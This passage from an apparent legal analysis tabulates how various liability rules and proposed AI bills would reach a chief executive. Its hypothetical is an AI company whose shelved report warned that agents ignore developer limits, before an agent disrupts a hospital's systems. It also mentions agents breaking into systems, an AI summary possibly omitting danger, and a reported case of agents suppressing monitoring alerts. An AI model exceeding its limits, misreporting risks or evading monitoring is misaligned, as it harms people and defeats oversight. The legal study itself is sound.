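Suppose the company in the example case develops AI agents, and the engineer warns in the report that the agents sometimes ignore the limits their developers set. After the vice-president shelves the report, an agent disrupts a hospital's computers, and patients die.

Under current American law, prosecutors would struggle to charge anyone unless somebody had lied about the risk. The table therefore assumes that legislators have extended each rule to AI developers and made it an offence for a company to run agents without adequate controls. It also assumes that the chief executive really did not know of the report.

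| Rule | What must be proved | Who must prove it | Does it reach the chief executive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessorial liability | The company's offence, and that the executive knew its essential facts and meant to take part | Prosecution | No |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | The violation, and that the executive had authority to prevent it and did not; perhaps negligence | Prosecution, once the accused has raised any claim of powerlessness | Probably |
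| Consent, connivance or neglect (UK) | The company's offence, and one of these links to the officer | Prosecution | Only if something should have prompted questions |
| Due diligence duty (Australia) | The officer did not take reasonable steps | Prosecution | Yes, if nobody checked what happened to engineers' reports |
| Industrial manslaughter (Australia) | The executive's serious negligence or recklessness caused a death | Prosecution | Unlikely |
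| Serious Accidents Punishment Act (South Korea) | A breach of the duty to run a safety system led to a death | Prosecution | Yes, if the system was inadequate and this led to the deaths |
| Duty to report defects (US nuclear law) | A knowing and conscious failure to notify the regulator | Regulator | No |
| Obstruction of a regulator | The executive meant to impede a proceeding | Prosecution | No |
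| FTC order | The company's unfair or deceptive practice, and the executive's participation or authority to control it | FTC | Yes, but only with an order on future conduct |
| Certification (Wyden bill) | The executive knew that the signed report was false | Prosecution | No |
| Named manager (Online Safety Act) | The company mishandled a demand for information, and the manager did not take all reasonable steps | Prosecution | Only if the company had named the chief executive |
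| Disobeying a regulator's order (Online Safety Act) | The company disobeyed, with the officer's consent, connivance or neglect | Prosecution | Only after an order |
| Presumption of responsibility (UK banking, abandoned) | A breach in the executive's area; then that the executive took reasonable steps | Regulator for the breach; executive for the steps | Yes, unless the executive proves reasonable steps |
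| Duty of responsibility (UK banking) | A breach in the executive's area, and a lack of reasonable steps | Regulator | Only with evidence of poor supervision |
| Proposal 9 (ALRC, withdrawn) | The company's offence and the officer's influence; then that the officer took reasonable measures | Regulator first; then the officer | Yes, unless the officer proves reasonable measures |
| Accountability model | The prohibited act; then that the company honestly investigated and disciplined those responsible | Prosecution first; then the company | Only if the investigation finds a link, or for a dishonest report |
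| Adverse inference | Someone meant to deprive the other side of lost records | The side that wants the inference | Only if involved in the loss |
| Diamantis's rule | The company controlled the agent and benefited from it, and a pattern shows a guilty mind | Prosecution | Not by itself |
| Slabe's offence | The agent caused serious harm; then that the company took reasonable precautions | Prosecution for the harm; company for the precautions | No |
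| Hawley–Murphy bill | Inadequate safeguards, and negligence or recklessness about hacking | Apparently the prosecution | Only if "developer" includes officers and negligence is enough |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A breach of the ban or pause, and probably knowledge of what the system could do | Presumably the prosecution | Only if the system was prohibited |

An AI company's chief executive might find it harder than most executives to claim ignorance. Since the disclosures of 2026, anyone running such a company knows that agents sometimes break into other people's systems. The disclosures were a warning, like the FDA's letter to John Park about rodents in Philadelphia. That warning does not prove that the chief executive knew about this engineer's report, but it was a good reason for them to ask whether there were any reports like it.

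Finding out who concealed the warning could also be harder. At an AI company, an AI system may well have written the chief executive's summary. If it left the danger out, it may have done so without anyone deciding to hide anything, or the vice-president may have told it to keep the summary positive. The company may have a record of the instructions the system received, which would be better evidence than a human assistant's memory. But those records are only useful if they are complete. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint refers to an OpenAI report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Requiring a named person to sign every decision to close a serious safety report would at least leave one person who had to have read it.
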